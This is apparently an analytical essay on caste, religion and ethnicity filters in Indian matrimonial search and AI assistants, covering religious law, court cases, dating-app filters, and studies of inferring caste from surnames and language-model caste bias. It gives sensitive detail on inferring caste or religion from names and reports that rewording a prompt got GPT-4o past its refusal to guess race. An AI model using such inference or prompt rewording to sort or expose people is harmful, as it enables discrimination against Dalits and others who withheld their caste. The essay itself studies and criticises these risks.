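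Learning why she wants the filter is even harder. A woman who says "My parents want our community only" may agree with them, defer to them or be afraid. Asking her directly may not help, because a frightened woman has reason to say that everything is fine, especially if her father can read the conversation.

A question is therefore worth asking only if the answer would change what the assistant does. If the woman asks for the nine profiles and gives no sign of disagreement, the assistant can provide them. Questioning only her caste filter would be the moralising that defenders object to.

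If a woman writes that her parents want one thing and she wants another, the assistant doesn't know which instruction to follow, so it can ask whose criteria the list should use. That question is neutral and would make equal sense if her parents had insisted on engineers. If she mentions threats or says she isn't allowed out, the assistant should first check that she can talk privately, since a list of shelters left on a shared phone could make things worse. It should then ask whether she is safe and whether she wants information about legal or police protection.

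When a parent is clearly the one typing, the assistant can usefully ask whether the daughter knows about the search and has said what she wants. This is a weak safeguard because the parent can lie, but the question takes only one line, and a mother who hasn't yet asked her daughter may decide to do so before writing to families.

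## How religion and ethnicity filters differ from caste filters

A mother who asks an assistant for "Hindu boys only", or for a Bengali daughter-in-law, is using the same kind of filter as the parents in Pune. An assistant that treats caste differently from religion or ethnicity needs a reason, and the arguments for and against caste filters suggest four tests:

- Does the criterion carry information about what a person believes or how he lives?
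- Can a person change it?
- Does it rank groups?
- Does it remove people whom society already treats as inferior?

A filter is easier to defend if it reveals how someone lives, because the couple will share a household. Bedi is more lenient about religion, partly because a suitor can convert. The main objections to caste filters are that castes are ranked and that some are already subordinated.

| Criterion | Information about belief or practice | Changeable | Ranks groups | Removes a subordinated group |
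|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Usually a good deal | Often, at a cost | Not in itself | Depends on the country |
| Region or language, such as Bengali | Language and food | Partly | Weakly | Sometimes |
| Race, such as "Asian" | Little | No | Yes, in many countries | Often |
| Jati | Some customs and diet | No | Yes | Yes, if a higher caste is filtering |
| "No SC" | Almost none | No | Yes | Always |

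### What religions require

Many religions restrict whom a follower may marry, so users may set a religion filter out of duty as well as preference. Most Muslim jurists allow a Muslim man to marry a Jewish or Christian woman but allow a Muslim woman to marry only a Muslim. Most also forbid both men and women to marry a Hindu who hasn't converted. Some modern scholars dispute the rule for women, and in 2017 Tunisia lifted its ban on Muslim women marrying non-Muslim men.

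Traditional Jewish law doesn't recognise a marriage between a Jew and a non-Jew. Orthodox and Conservative rabbis won't conduct one, but many Reform rabbis will. The Catholic Church allows Catholics to marry non-Catholics, but they need permission to marry a baptised Christian from another church and a dispensation to marry someone unbaptised. In either case, the Catholic must promise to do everything possible to raise the children as Catholics.

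Some Hindus regard marriage within the jati as a religious duty, so duty alone doesn't distinguish religion filters from caste filters. A clearer difference is that Islam and Judaism accept converts. A man who converts to Islam meets a Muslim woman's requirement for a Muslim husband, but he can't join a jati he wasn't born into.

A religious label is only a rough guide to practice. Someone who wants a husband who prays can ask about prayer, as the Muslim marriage app Muzz does. Joining a site built for one faith already filters by religion, so searches there are about observance, sect, ethnicity or caste.

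### The Parsis and the survival argument

Zoroastrianism is a harder case because its main Indian community, the Parsis, doesn't traditionally accept converts. The Parsis descend from Zoroastrians who came from Iran more than a thousand years ago. A child needs a Parsi father to count as a Parsi, according to *The potential impact of intermarriage on the population decline of the Parsis* (Shroff and Castro, 2011), so only men can marry outside the community and have children who count as Parsis. According to DW, a petition to strike down the 1908 Bombay High Court judgment behind this rule is before the Supreme Court.

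Parsis disagree about the status of women who marry out. D'Cunha (2026), in *The gendered cost of exogamy for India's Parsi women*, argues against excluding them. She writes that they may lose access to fire temples, Zoroastrian funeral rites and community housing, although the Parsi governing bodies in Delhi and Kolkata impose no such ban. Goolrokh Gupta, a Parsi who married a Hindu, went to court over her right to attend her parents' last rites. In 2012 the Gujarat High Court held that her marriage had ended her membership of the community unless a court declared otherwise, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Parsi Excommunication*. The Supreme Court later let her attend under an interim order, and the wider question is now before nine judges.

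A Parsi woman who asks for only Parsi men may therefore want to make sure she can attend her mother's funeral. She may also want to help her community survive. India's Parsi population fell from 114,890 in 1941 to 69,601 in 2001.

Shroff and Castro found that intermarriage has little to do with the decline in Mumbai's Parsi population. They projected that the population would fall from 46,557 in 2001 to about 20,100 in 2051 if fertility stayed at 0.89 children per woman. Accepting the children of women who married out would add only about 400 people. Doubling the rate of intermarriage would change the total by fewer than 100, because non-Parsi women who marry Parsi men also have Parsi children.

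This weakens the claim that the community will die out unless Parsis marry each other, but a Parsi-only search might still help the community. Fertility is low partly because many Parsis marry late or never. Shroff and Castro cite a 1999 survey in which 30% of Parsi women stayed single all their lives, and they note that the community's small size makes partners hard to find. A search that introduced Parsis who would otherwise have stayed single might lead to more births, which the projection didn't model because it held fertility fixed.

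### A church that required descent

A category that looks religious can also depend on ancestry. The Knanaya Catholics of Kerala believe they descend from 72 families of Jewish-Christian migrants from Mesopotamia. Their archeparchy, the equivalent of an archdiocese, refused to let members stay if they married Catholics from outside the community. Onmanorama (2026) reports that Justin John, a Knanaya Catholic, wanted to marry a Catholic from a neighbouring parish. The Church wouldn't permit the wedding unless he left the archeparchy, so the couple exchanged garlands outside her church.

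A "Knanaya only" filter resembles a jati filter in two ways. It reveals little about belief, since the Knanaya share their faith with other Catholics, and it selects for a group that nobody can join by converting. Kerala Kaumudi's *'Same-caste marriage clause within Knanaya Church illegal', says High Court* (2026) uses the word "caste" for the Church's rule on marrying within the group.

In March 2026 the Kerala High Court held that the Church could not expel Knanaya Catholics for marrying other Catholics. Bar and Bench's *Excommunicating Knanaya Catholics who marry outside community unconstitutional* reports that the judge found endogamy was neither a binding custom nor an essential religious practice. He said individuals could still choose to marry within the group, but the institution could not enforce or even encourage it.

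The ruling concerns a church with power over its members' sacraments, so it doesn't set rules for matchmakers. But it draws a line similar to the one between a person choosing a spouse and an intermediary, and it also objects to encouragement. The Supreme Court could still reverse it. Onmanorama's *Supreme Court's Sabarimala verdict due before Christmas* (2026) reports that the Court has postponed the Church's petitions to 5 January 2027, without suspending the judgment, so that the nine judges considering the Parsi case and several other disputes over religious practice can rule first.

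### Anti-conversion laws and interfaith couples

In India, marrying outside one's religion can also bring a police investigation. According to D'Souza's *6 years* (2026), 13 states had anti-conversion laws by August 2026. One of them is Maharashtra, where Pune is. Its new law punishes converting someone by force, fraud or allurement with up to seven years in prison. Religion Watch's *Religious conversion under pressure in India* (2026) notes that the law makes it a crime to promise marriage as an incentive to convert.

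Mohammad Faiz Khan, who runs a food cart in Mumbai, married Shravani Rane in October 2026 after a three-year relationship. They used the Special Marriage Act, which doesn't require either spouse to convert. Rane's mother went to the police in November, after their reception invitation gave the bride the additional name "Ayesha" and mentioned a *nikah*, a Muslim wedding. Rane told the Hindustan Times that she had not converted and that the marriage was her own decision (*Mumbai's first anti-conversion case turns newly-weds' lives upside down*). Joshi's *Mumbai Sessions Court Grants Anticipatory Bail In First Case* reports that a court granted Khan bail before any arrest, having found no evidence so far of a forced conversion or a nikah.

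Relatives have often started such cases. They filed 12 of 14 early high-profile complaints in Uttar Pradesh, and the women filed the other two, according to Outlook India's *When The State Acts As Gatekeeper of the Heart*. The magazine adds that these laws can require the accused to prove that a conversion was voluntary. Fourteen prominent cases may not be typical, but the Mumbai complaint fits the same pattern.

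Interfaith couples therefore have no safe way to marry. The Special Marriage Act lets them marry without converting but requires a notice that relatives may see. I-CONnect's *Indian anti conversion laws have no place in a constitutional democracy* cites research in several districts of Uttar Pradesh, where only 56% of applications under the act ended in marriage. It adds that interfaith couples seem to prefer a religious marriage even if one of them has to convert. But that conversion can become the basis for a criminal complaint.

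Challenges to the anti-conversion laws have been before the Supreme Court since 2020. The court sent them to a three-judge bench in February 2026, as The Telegraph India's *Supreme Court refers anti-conversion laws challenge to three-judge bench* reports. The government relies on a 1977 judgment that upheld bans on conversion by force, fraud or inducement. According to Christianity Daily's *India's Supreme Court to Review Anti-Conversion Laws in 12 States*, the petitioners rely on the judgment that restored Hadiya's marriage.

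These laws give some users a reason to search within their own religion that has nothing to do with disliking another. They also make religion harder to change than Bedi assumes, since a man who asks his fiancée to convert before the wedding may risk prison. If a Hindu woman asks about marrying a Muslim, an assistant can explain the law, but it shouldn't describe the risk as a fact about Muslim men, because the risk comes from the law and from the relatives who use it.

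### Why some dating apps dropped ethnicity filters

Grindr, a dating app for gay men and other LGBTQ people, once let paying users filter by labels such as "Asian", "Black" and "Latino". Even after Grindr banned phrases such as "No Asians" from profiles, these users could still exclude people with the filter. Inverse's *It's About Time* reports that executives kept the filter because they didn't want to remove a feature that also helped non-white users find each other.

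On 1 June 2020, a week after a police officer killed George Floyd, Grindr said it would remove its ethnicity filter in support of Black Lives Matter. Inverse's *Grindr said it wouldnt allow filtering by ethnicity but still does* reports that the filter was still there five updates later, and that the company then promised to remove it by the end of the month. Lim (2020) argues in *Grindr is deleting its 'ethnicity filter'* that the filter had helped create a culture in which users felt emboldened to express racism.

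Bloomberg News' *Dating apps debate race filters as empowering or discriminating* (2020) reports that other companies responded differently. Scruff, another gay dating app, pledged to remove its own filters to fight racism. Match Group had no ethnicity filter on Tinder but kept one on Hinge. Hinge said removing it would "disempower" minorities, who would have to look through many profiles from the majority to find someone with similar experiences. Match also said minority users had asked for such filters, and that nearly half of East Asian users on one of its apps set an ethnic preference.

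That figure supports the minority users' argument less than it seems to, because Match didn't say which ethnicities these users chose. Some may have been looking for other East Asians and some for white partners. The argument is still plausible. A Korean American in a mostly white town may never come across another Korean profile unless she can search for one, while a white user there sees mostly white profiles even without a filter.

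The argument therefore supports a tool for finding members of a scarce group, but gives little support to letting a white user remove every Black profile. The same filter can do both. Adam Cohen-Aslatei, who had managed a gay dating app and was by then promoting a dating app of his own, told Bloomberg News that users were "paying more basically to discriminate".

Researchers have looked for racial hierarchy in who contacts whom. In one study cited by Bloomberg News, white users of a popular dating site sent 80% of their first messages to other white people and 3% to Black people. Black users were ten times as likely to contact white users as the reverse. These numbers partly reflect who was on the site. If it had ten white users for every Black user, the same tenfold gap would appear even if everyone messaged people at random. The lower reply rates for Black women and Asian men on OkCupid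 are better evidence of hierarchy, since they measure how people responded to messages they had already received.

Ethnicity in Indian matchmaking often means region and language, from which a family can learn more about a person's daily life than an American can from the label "Asian". A family that asks for a Marathi speaker may just want the grandparents to be able to talk to the groom, and he could learn the language. But "no one from the North-East" would be closer to a racial filter, because people from India's north-eastern states often face abuse over their appearance in other parts of the country.

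Skin tone does badly on all four tests, because it reveals nothing about how a person lives and because Indian families have long ranked people by it. When a user first complained about Shaadi.com's skin-tone filter, the company replied that most parents required it, according to The Swaddle. The company dropped the filter overnight after a petition gained support.

### When one label mixes several criteria

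A "community" label on a matrimonial site can combine caste with language or religion. "Tamil Brahmin" and "Bengali Kayastha" each name a region and a caste. A family that chooses one of these labels may care mostly about the language, but the filter will also remove speakers of that language from other castes. An assistant that can read whole profiles could search by language alone.

Caste also divides religious communities whose teachings reject it. Under the official Sikh code of conduct, Sikhs should marry without regard to caste, yet people who place matrimonial advertisements often seek a "Jat Sikh", from a powerful landowning caste. Among South Asian Muslims, families who claim descent from Arab, Persian or Central Asian nobility have traditionally ranked above the descendants of local converts. A "Muslim only" search doesn't filter by this rank, but a search for "Syed", a title claimed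 by descendants of the Prophet, may.

Christians have similar divisions. Many Dalits became Christians, but under Indian law only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists can be classed as members of Scheduled Castes (SC). A literal "no SC" filter would therefore not exclude a Dalit Christian, even though the family might reject him for the same reason as a Dalit Hindu.

Sect filters usually resemble religion filters. Sunni and Shia Muslims differ in law and ritual, and a person can move from one sect to the other. But some sects are largely hereditary. The Dawoodi Bohras are a Shia community with roots in Gujarat. They have their own religious leadership, language and customs, and most are born into the community. A "Bohra only" filter therefore carries a lot of information about belief and practice but is hard for an outsider to satisfy.

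An assistant has to consider what each label selects for, because whether a field is named "religion" or "caste" isn't enough to decide which rule to apply. For example, "Catholic" and "Knanaya Catholic" might appear in the same menu, although only the first is open to converts.

### "Own group yes, named exclusion no"

One proposed rule avoids much of this classification. The assistant would help users find people from their own group, whether they define it by religion, ethnicity or caste, but refuse to exclude a group they name. A Brahmin could ask for Brahmins, a Dalit for Dalits and a Parsi for Parsis, but no one could ask for "any Hindu except SC".

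The four tests support the refusal. Scheduled Caste Hindus share the family's religion. As with "no SC" in Pune, a family open to every other Hindu community is unlikely to be filtering for shared customs, so the most likely remaining reason is caste rank.

The three permitted requests seem to differ in their effects. The Parsi's request selects a small religious minority and excludes nearly everyone else in India, without singling anyone out. The Dalit's request may protect her from contempt, although it can exclude other Dalits if she asks for a single caste. The Brahmin's request may also reflect shared ritual, but it selects the group at the top of the hierarchy and excludes everyone below it. A rule based only on whether the group is the user's own does not account for these differences.

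The rule also doesn't help the people the filter removes. In the Pune file, it would forbid "no SC", which removes only the four Dalits, but allow "our community only", which removes those four and 15 other men. Grindr's ban on "No Asians" had the same weakness while the app still had its ethnicity filter.

Users can also choose how broadly to define their own group. A Brahmin can truthfully say that he belongs to the General Category and ask for "General Category only". This sounds like a request to include his own group, but it excludes every SC, ST and OBC profile. The assistant could limit "own group" to a single jati, but it would need a different definition for Parsis, Sunnis and Bengalis.

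The ban on named exclusions can be too strict as well. It would stop a Dalit woman from excluding a caste whose members have attacked her family. Nor could a Hindu woman exclude Muslim men on the grounds that she expects to have to convert, though some would marry her without asking that. An assistant could instead offer to look for men who don't expect a wife to convert, which would meet her concern without excluding a whole religion. If a family asks for "No SC" only because of rank, the assistant has no similar substitute to offer.

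Judging filters only by their effects would create the opposite problem. If an assistant refused every hard filter that removed all the Dalits from a list, it would also have to refuse the Parsi's search, which leaves no Hindu Dalits in the results. To allow her search and refuse the Brahmin's, it would again have to judge where each group ranks.

Supporters of allowing requests for one's own group but refusing named exclusions can still defend this as a rule about which instructions an assistant should accept. "Any Hindu except SC" expresses a judgement about Dalits that "Brahmin only" may not, and an assistant can recognise the difference from the wording alone, which is a reason to refuse the exclusion. But if the aim is to let more families see Dalit candidates, the assistant has to treat "Brahmin only" as a soft preference.

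## Inferring caste from surnames, regions and language

A caste filter works only on profiles that state a caste, and many don't. Twelve of the 40 men in the Pune file left theirs out, and some dating apps have no caste field. If the woman's mother asks which of the 12 are "probably ours", the assistant has to guess from surnames, home towns and languages. A recommendation program can make a similar guess without anyone asking, because it learns from clicks which profiles appeal to the same people.

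Relatives have long guessed at caste from surnames, regions and language, as when an aunt in Pune recognises the surnames of her own region. An AI assistant is trained on text about naming customs from all over India, so it can make these guesses across many regions, and it can sort a thousand profiles as easily as 12.

### A surname as evidence

Suppose a site has 1,000 men, and 100 of them (10%) belong to the user's community. One surname is borne by 20% of that community and by 2% of everyone else. That makes 20 men inside the community and 18 outside it, so a man with the surname has a 20 in 38 chance of belonging, or about 53%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

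P(member | surname) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.53

The surname is ten times as common inside the community as outside, but there are nine times as many outsiders, so a guess that a man with the surname belongs to the community is right only about 53% of the time. Not having the surname is even weaker evidence. Of the 962 men with other surnames, 80 belong to the community, so the chance of membership falls only from 10% to about 8%.

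Now suppose the man's combination of region and language is also three times as common among members as among others. The odds that he is a member rise from 20:18 to 60:18, or a probability of about 77%. An assistant that labelled every such man a member would still be wrong in nearly one case in four.

The second step assumes that surname and region are independent within each group, so that members with the surname are no more likely than other members to come from that region, and likewise for outsiders. This is often false because surnames cluster in particular places. If everyone with this surname comes from the same region, whatever his caste, then knowing a man's region adds nothing and the true chance is still 53%. Counting language as a separate clue would increase the error, because most people from a region speak its language, so language adds little once the region is known. Multiplying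 the odds by three for region and by three again for language would give 91%.

American researchers use the same calculation, called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), to estimate race from surnames and addresses. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) examined voter lists in Florida and North Carolina and found that surname and place were linked within racial groups. BISG assumes they are not, so its estimates were systematically inaccurate. *ℓBISG* (2026) tested a newer version of the method and found that, for most groups, it performed worse where this assumption was further from true.

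In India, knowing a person's state as well as their name seems to help only a little in inferring caste. Vahini, Bantupalli and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding Demographic un-fairness from Indian Names*, trained programs on the records of an engineering entrance exam, which gave each candidate's name, state and official category. The best program told General candidates from those in the reserved categories (SC, ST and OBC) about 73% of the time from the name alone, and about 75% with the state added. A home district might help more, since a state can have tens of millions of people.

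### Why names mislead

Many Indian surnames refer to a village, an occupation or a title that a ruler once granted, and families from several castes may share a surname. A surname can also suggest a high caste in one state and a low caste in another.

Some people change their names to avoid being identified by caste. A Dalit family may adopt a surname that neighbours don't connect with any caste, and opponents of caste may drop their surnames. In Tamil Nadu, where a twentieth-century movement campaigned against caste surnames, many people use their father's initial instead. Elsewhere in the south, the last word of a man's name may be his father's given name. A program that looks it up as a family surname will then be inferring caste from a given name. Vahini and colleagues add that people in different states write the parts of a name in different orders, and that a woman's name may include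 her father's.

Marriage and migration cause further errors. If a divorced woman has kept her husband's surname, it is a clue to his caste rather than hers. The son of an inter-caste couple usually has his father's surname, which gives no information about his mother's caste. A Gujarati family that moved to Pune two generations ago may list Pune as its home town and Marathi as its language, so an assistant would interpret its surname as if the family came from Maharashtra.

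### Name-classification tools

The *outkast* software package's makers have changed their view of guessing caste from surnames. An older version offered to "estimate caste" from a surname, birth year and state, so that people could expose and fight unfairness. It drew on records of more than 140 million people in 19 states from India's 2011 Socio-Economic and Caste Census.

The current version, appeler's *Outkast*, released in August 2026, uses the same census but is presented as a lookup table rather than a classifier. It gives the proportions of SC, ST and other people among those with a given surname, state and birth year. Its instructions tell users not to label people with it or "fill a missing sensitive attribute", which is what the mother in Pune wants done. It omits any combination of surname, state and birth year with fewer than 100 records. This removes over 92% of the combinations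 but keeps about 83% of the records, since most people have common surnames.

The table puts everyone outside the SC and ST categories, including Brahmins and OBCs, under "other", so it could do little to help a family find a match in its own jati. It would suit only a matrimonial search that specifies "no SC".

Religion is usually easier than caste to infer from a name, at least for the largest groups. Muslim names in South Asia mostly come from Arabic, Persian and Turkish, while Hindu names come from Sanskrit or the Dravidian languages of the south. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2020), in *It's All in the Name*, trained programs on the names of people in about 115,000 rural households. Working from a single name, their most accurate program correctly identified 97% of Hindus and 93% of Muslims, but only 64% of Christians and 42% of Jains. Indian converts to Christianity often keep their original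 names, and Jain names resemble Hindu ones. Adding the name of a parent or spouse improved accuracy for most groups, and a biodata usually gives the father's name.

A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still perform poorly on a minority. The documentation for Pranaam, a package that classifies names as Muslim or not, reports 98% accuracy on names outside its training data. When its developers tested a version on 92,897 household heads from another source, it was right 96% of the time but missed 26% of the Muslims, and about one in eight of the people it labelled Muslim were not. These figures imply that only about 10% of the household heads were Muslim, so a program that labelled everyone non-Muslim would have been about 90% accurate.

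### What language models can guess

General language models can now infer caste from names and districts without special training. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) gave models Indian names and districts and asked them to choose one of the four official categories (General, OBC, SC or ST). The names came from land records in Bihar and a list of elected village heads in Rajasthan. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026), used 300 names from each source, with 75 in each category, so random guessing would score 25%.

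| Model | Correct in Bihar | Correct in Rajasthan |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.3% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 64.0% | 39.0% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 58.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 51.7% | 27.3% |

Gemini, the best model, did much better in Bihar than in Rajasthan because many Bihari surnames indicate caste, while surnames in Rajasthan seem to do so less consistently. The difference was largest for Dalits. Gemini recognised 93% of Scheduled Caste names in Bihar and 56% in Rajasthan. The weaker models sometimes strongly favoured one category. In Rajasthan, GLM-5-Turbo identified most General-category village heads but under 3% of Scheduled Caste ones, and Qwen3.5-Plus apparently labelled nearly everyone Scheduled Tribe.

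Dasanaike also reports a much higher accuracy, 99.2%, for Gemini on the 131 members of parliament elected in 2024 from seats reserved for Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes. But the model only had to choose between those two categories, so the result doesn't show that it can tell a Dalit from a Brahmin. These politicians are also public figures, and the model's training data may include information about some of them.

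None of these tests asked for a jati. The error rate would probably be higher with thousands of jatis instead of four categories. Economists have inferred jatis from surnames, for example in *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026), which looks for caste ties between politicians and company directors. The researchers first used a program to select Hindu names and automatically accepted only those it rated above 90% probability. The program was correct for 96% of the names it selected, but that figure doesn't measure how accurately the later steps identified jatis.

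A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to how reliable its guess is. Dasanaike compared GPT-4o's stated probabilities for the race of Florida voters with their recorded race and found the model overconfident, more so than Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Newer models were not reliably better at guessing race.

Whether a model guesses a person's background can depend on how the prompt is worded. When asked to infer the race of 2,000 Florida voters from only a name, a location and a short instruction, GPT-4o refused or gave an answer outside the permitted categories for 1,842 of them. When the prompt called the model an expert in names and listed the categories, it gave a permitted answer every time. These tests covered only race in the United States, but they suggest that rewording a prompt might also overcome a model's refusal to infer caste.

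### The Infosys ruling

An American court has considered what people should be able to prove when they sort others by surname. Four former employees or applicants claimed that the Indian technology company Infosys discriminated against people who were not South Asian. Their expert, the labour economist David Neumark, calculated that about 89% of the company's American workforce was South Asian, compared with 11% in the relevant industry. Infosys lacked some of the information he needed about people's backgrounds, so he relied partly on their names.

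Neumark listed the surnames of employees whose recorded national origin was in South Asia and kept those that at least two employees shared. He removed 63 that sounded clearly non-South Asian to him. He then compared the remaining surnames with those of job applicants and other employees, and classed everyone who matched as South Asian and everyone else as not.

On 13 July 2026, the federal appeal court in Chicago upheld the exclusion of Neumark's evidence and the judgment in favour of Infosys. According to the opinion, published on FindLaw as *Koehler v. Infosys Technologies Limited, Inc*, Neumark admitted that he had no experience of matching names and no expertise in recognising South Asian ones. The plaintiffs had also given the trial court no evidence that anyone had tested the method or measured its error rate. The judges noted that some surnames that sound Western are common in India,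 particularly in former Portuguese colonies.

The court did not rule out name matching in general. On appeal, the plaintiffs offered new evidence that the method was reliable, and the judges replied "Maybe so" but held that the evidence came too late. Neumark's task was also easier than guessing caste, since he only had to separate South Asians from everyone else. An assistant that tells a mother in Pune which men belong to her jati is making a finer distinction, usually with no measured error rate for that jati.

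### How a recommender learns caste without the field

Removing the caste field from a site prevents users from filtering by it directly, but the site's recommendations can still sort people by caste. Suppose members of one man's caste make up 10% of users but 60% of those who open his profile, perhaps because they recognise his surname. The program has no record of anyone's caste, but it does record that these users tend to open the same profiles. It then shows the man to others with similar histories, most of whom also belong to his caste.

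The engineers could delete surnames too, but home town, mother tongue, diet and gotra would still carry some information about caste. Matrimonial apps also ask users to upload a *kundali*, a Hindu birth chart that Hyperallergic describes as partly based on caste. Even if the site deleted all of these fields, the click histories of users who choose by caste would still reflect that preference. Sen adds that a user may think she found her matches through her own taste.

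A language model can also infer a missing caste from context. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) tested this by hiding the names of castes and religions in news passages and asking models to restore them. It scored a model's bias by the share of names the model restored correctly. A correct answer might show only that the model knows which groups protest about job quotas in Uttar Pradesh, not that it is prejudiced. But researchers can use the same method to check whether deleting a word has hidden the group.

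Such clues seem to affect a model's judgement mainly when it has little else to go on. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tested models with passages that hinted at people's group without naming it. When the passage didn't contain the answer to a question, open-weight models (those anyone can download) leaned towards stereotypes about caste more than about any other trait, with an average bias score of 0.60. Two commercial models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.23 and 0.15. When the passage did contain the answer, the caste scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14. *Invisible Filters* (2025) found that adding caste clues to candidates' names had no significant effect on how language models scored transcripts of Indian job interviews.

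These results are compatible, because a full interview gives a model much more information besides the name than a short biodata and a vague question about "family fit" do. The audit *Sima AIunty* found that models favour same-caste matches when profiles state a caste, but no published study seems to have tested whether they do the same when they have to infer the caste.

### Harm to the man who left it blank

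If the assistant guesses a man's caste correctly, it reveals something he chose not to say. If it guesses wrongly, a family may reject him for a caste that isn't his. A more accurate model would make fewer wrong guesses but expose more men who chose not to state their caste, so better technology alone can't solve the problem.

A Dalit man may have left the caste field blank because he has learned that families stop replying once they know his caste, and he wants them to meet him first. In Bihar, the best model recognised Dalit names more reliably than those of any other category, so inferring caste from names there would most reliably expose the people with the strongest reason to keep it private.

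The assistant's guess about the man's caste adds little when his surname is local and familiar, because the mother would work it out anyway. That is less true when his family comes from another state. Her family has a fair interest in knowing whom it may be joining, which gives her a reason to ask him. He could then explain, for example, that his parents come from two different castes. If the assistant guesses, he can't explain, because he doesn't know that anyone is discussing his caste.

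Wrong exclusions are also much harder to discover than wrong inclusions. The family will probably find out that the assistant wrongly included a man when they talk to him, but nobody contacts a man it excluded, so nobody learns of the error.

### What data protection law says

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may protect a guessed caste as sensitive information, because it restricts the use of data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin or religious beliefs. The regulation doesn't mention caste, and no European court seems to have decided whether caste counts as ethnic origin. However, the British tribunal in Ms Tirkey's case linked ethnic origins to descent, which supports the argument that it does.

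Inferring a sensitive trait can itself trigger the legal protection for sensitive data. In 2022 the European Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian rule that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. It held that a partner's name could reveal someone's sexual orientation, and that information that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly gets the same protection as a direct statement of it. By the same reasoning, a company that uses a surname to infer a protected trait would need the person's explicit consent or another of the law's exceptions, and sending a biodata to possible in-laws does not obviously give that consent.

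India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no category of sensitive data, although a 2019 draft had listed caste as sensitive. The act generally requires companies to get consent before using personal data, unless the use is on a short list of permitted purposes. It also requires them to keep data accurate if they are likely to use it for a decision affecting the person. But the rules published in November 2025 delay most of these duties until May 2027. The act doesn't cover data that people have made public themselves, which might exempt a surname on an open profile.

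Both laws exempt individuals who use data for personal or household purposes, so they don't stop the mother from guessing a man's caste. The company that runs the assistant can't rely on her exemption for its own use of the data. The GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but a man can't use it if he doesn't know about the guess. The Indian right to correction covers data that a company uses with the person's consent, so a caste guessed without consent seems to fall outside it, though making the guess may itself break the law.

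### Guessing caste to audit for bias

A matrimonial site has to know, at least roughly, which users are Dalit to check whether its recommendations hide them. Researchers face the same problem when official records omit caste. Vahini and colleagues applied their program to 4 million users of Koo, an Indian social network. They multiplied each person's number of posts by their number of followers and found that the total for the General group was about ten times that for the reserved groups. Such a study estimates a total for each group without revealing the caste of any particular user.

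Wrong guesses can still distort the totals. Suppose Dalit users get replies to 10% of their messages and other users to 20%. If a fifth of the people in each labelled group belong in the other, the audit will find reply rates of 12% and 18%. The measured gap is six points instead of ten, so the site looks fairer than it is. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines this kind of problem in American audits that guess race from names and addresses. Dasanaike also found that BISG made racial gaps among American voters look smaller than they were. When he used a classifier trained on a language model's guesses, the true gap fell within his margins of error in only 5 of 18 cases.

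*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) combines BISG with privacy protections to allow audits without exposing individuals, and warns that comparisons based on such estimates can be biased. An Indian matrimonial site can often avoid guessing caste, because many users state it. The site could compare outcomes among those users, or post matched test profiles that differ only in caste. If it must guess, it can keep the guesses away from the program that ranks profiles and delete them once it has the totals. India's data protection act makes an exception for research and statistics that meet government standards, provided nobody uses the data to make decisions about particular people.

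### The 12 undeclared profiles

Before looking at the names of the 12 men in Pune, the assistant would need a starting probability that each belongs to the family's community. The earlier example used 10%, but nine of the 28 men who stated a caste (32%) belong to it, and the file may come from a search already aimed at that community. Starting from 32% instead of 10% gives a very different answer for the same surname.

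| What the assistant knows | If 10% of such men belong | If 32% of such men belong |
|---|---|---|
| He has a different surname | 8% | 28% |
| He has the surname | 53% | 83% |
| He has the surname and fits the region and language | 77% | 93% |

Both starting figures may be wrong for men who left the field blank. Members of the community may have had good reason to state it to families looking for them, which would make them rarer among the men who didn't fill it in. Men from any community who oppose caste may be more common in that group.

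Suppose four of the 12 men have the surname and fit the region and language, and each has a 77% chance of belonging to the mother's community. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four belong is about 35%. The assistant would therefore probably present at least one man from another community as a member of hers, and it would miss any members among the other eight.

If the parents had asked for "no SC" instead, the assistant would be guessing which men to remove. The family would turn men away for a caste the men had not stated and might not belong to. The mother can avoid both kinds of error by asking all 12 families.

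## How language models rate matches across castes

An assistant asked which of two men would suit a family better may mark one down for his caste, even if the user has set no caste filter. To test whether language models do this, Naik and colleagues asked five of them to rate profiles that differed only in caste and income.

### How the audit worked

The researchers randomly selected 100 men's and 100 women's profiles from the Shaadi.com data that Rajadesingan and colleagues had collected. The profiles included age, education, job, city, complexion and diet, among other details, but no names or photographs. They made 25 versions of each profile, 5,000 in all, one for every combination of five caste labels (Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya, Shudra and Dalit) and five income ranges, from ₹2–4 lakh to ₹50–75 lakh a year. Since the versions of a profile were otherwise identical, any consistent difference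 in their ratings had to come from caste or income.

Each prompt told the model to answer as a 25-year-old bride or groom of a stated caste, whom the researchers call the evaluator. The model then rated a candidate of the opposite sex from 1 to 10 on three questions:

- Social acceptance: would the family and its wider circle accept the match?
- Cultural compatibility: how well do the two sides' values and everyday practices fit?
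- Marital stability: how likely is the marriage to last?

Every model rated every profile from the viewpoint of all five castes, which made 25,000 evaluations per model.

### GPT-5-nano's ratings

The researchers give the most detail on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The table shows its social acceptance scores when the evaluator is Brahmin, estimated with a regression that adjusts for the candidate's income, education, work, age and height.

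| Candidate's caste | Brahmin man rating women | Brahmin woman rating men |
|---|---|---|
| Brahmin | 9.76 | 8.18 |
| Kshatriya | 7.08 | 5.35 |
| Vaishya | 6.90 | 4.94 |
| Shudra | 6.56 | 4.54 |
| Dalit | 6.45 | 4.11 |

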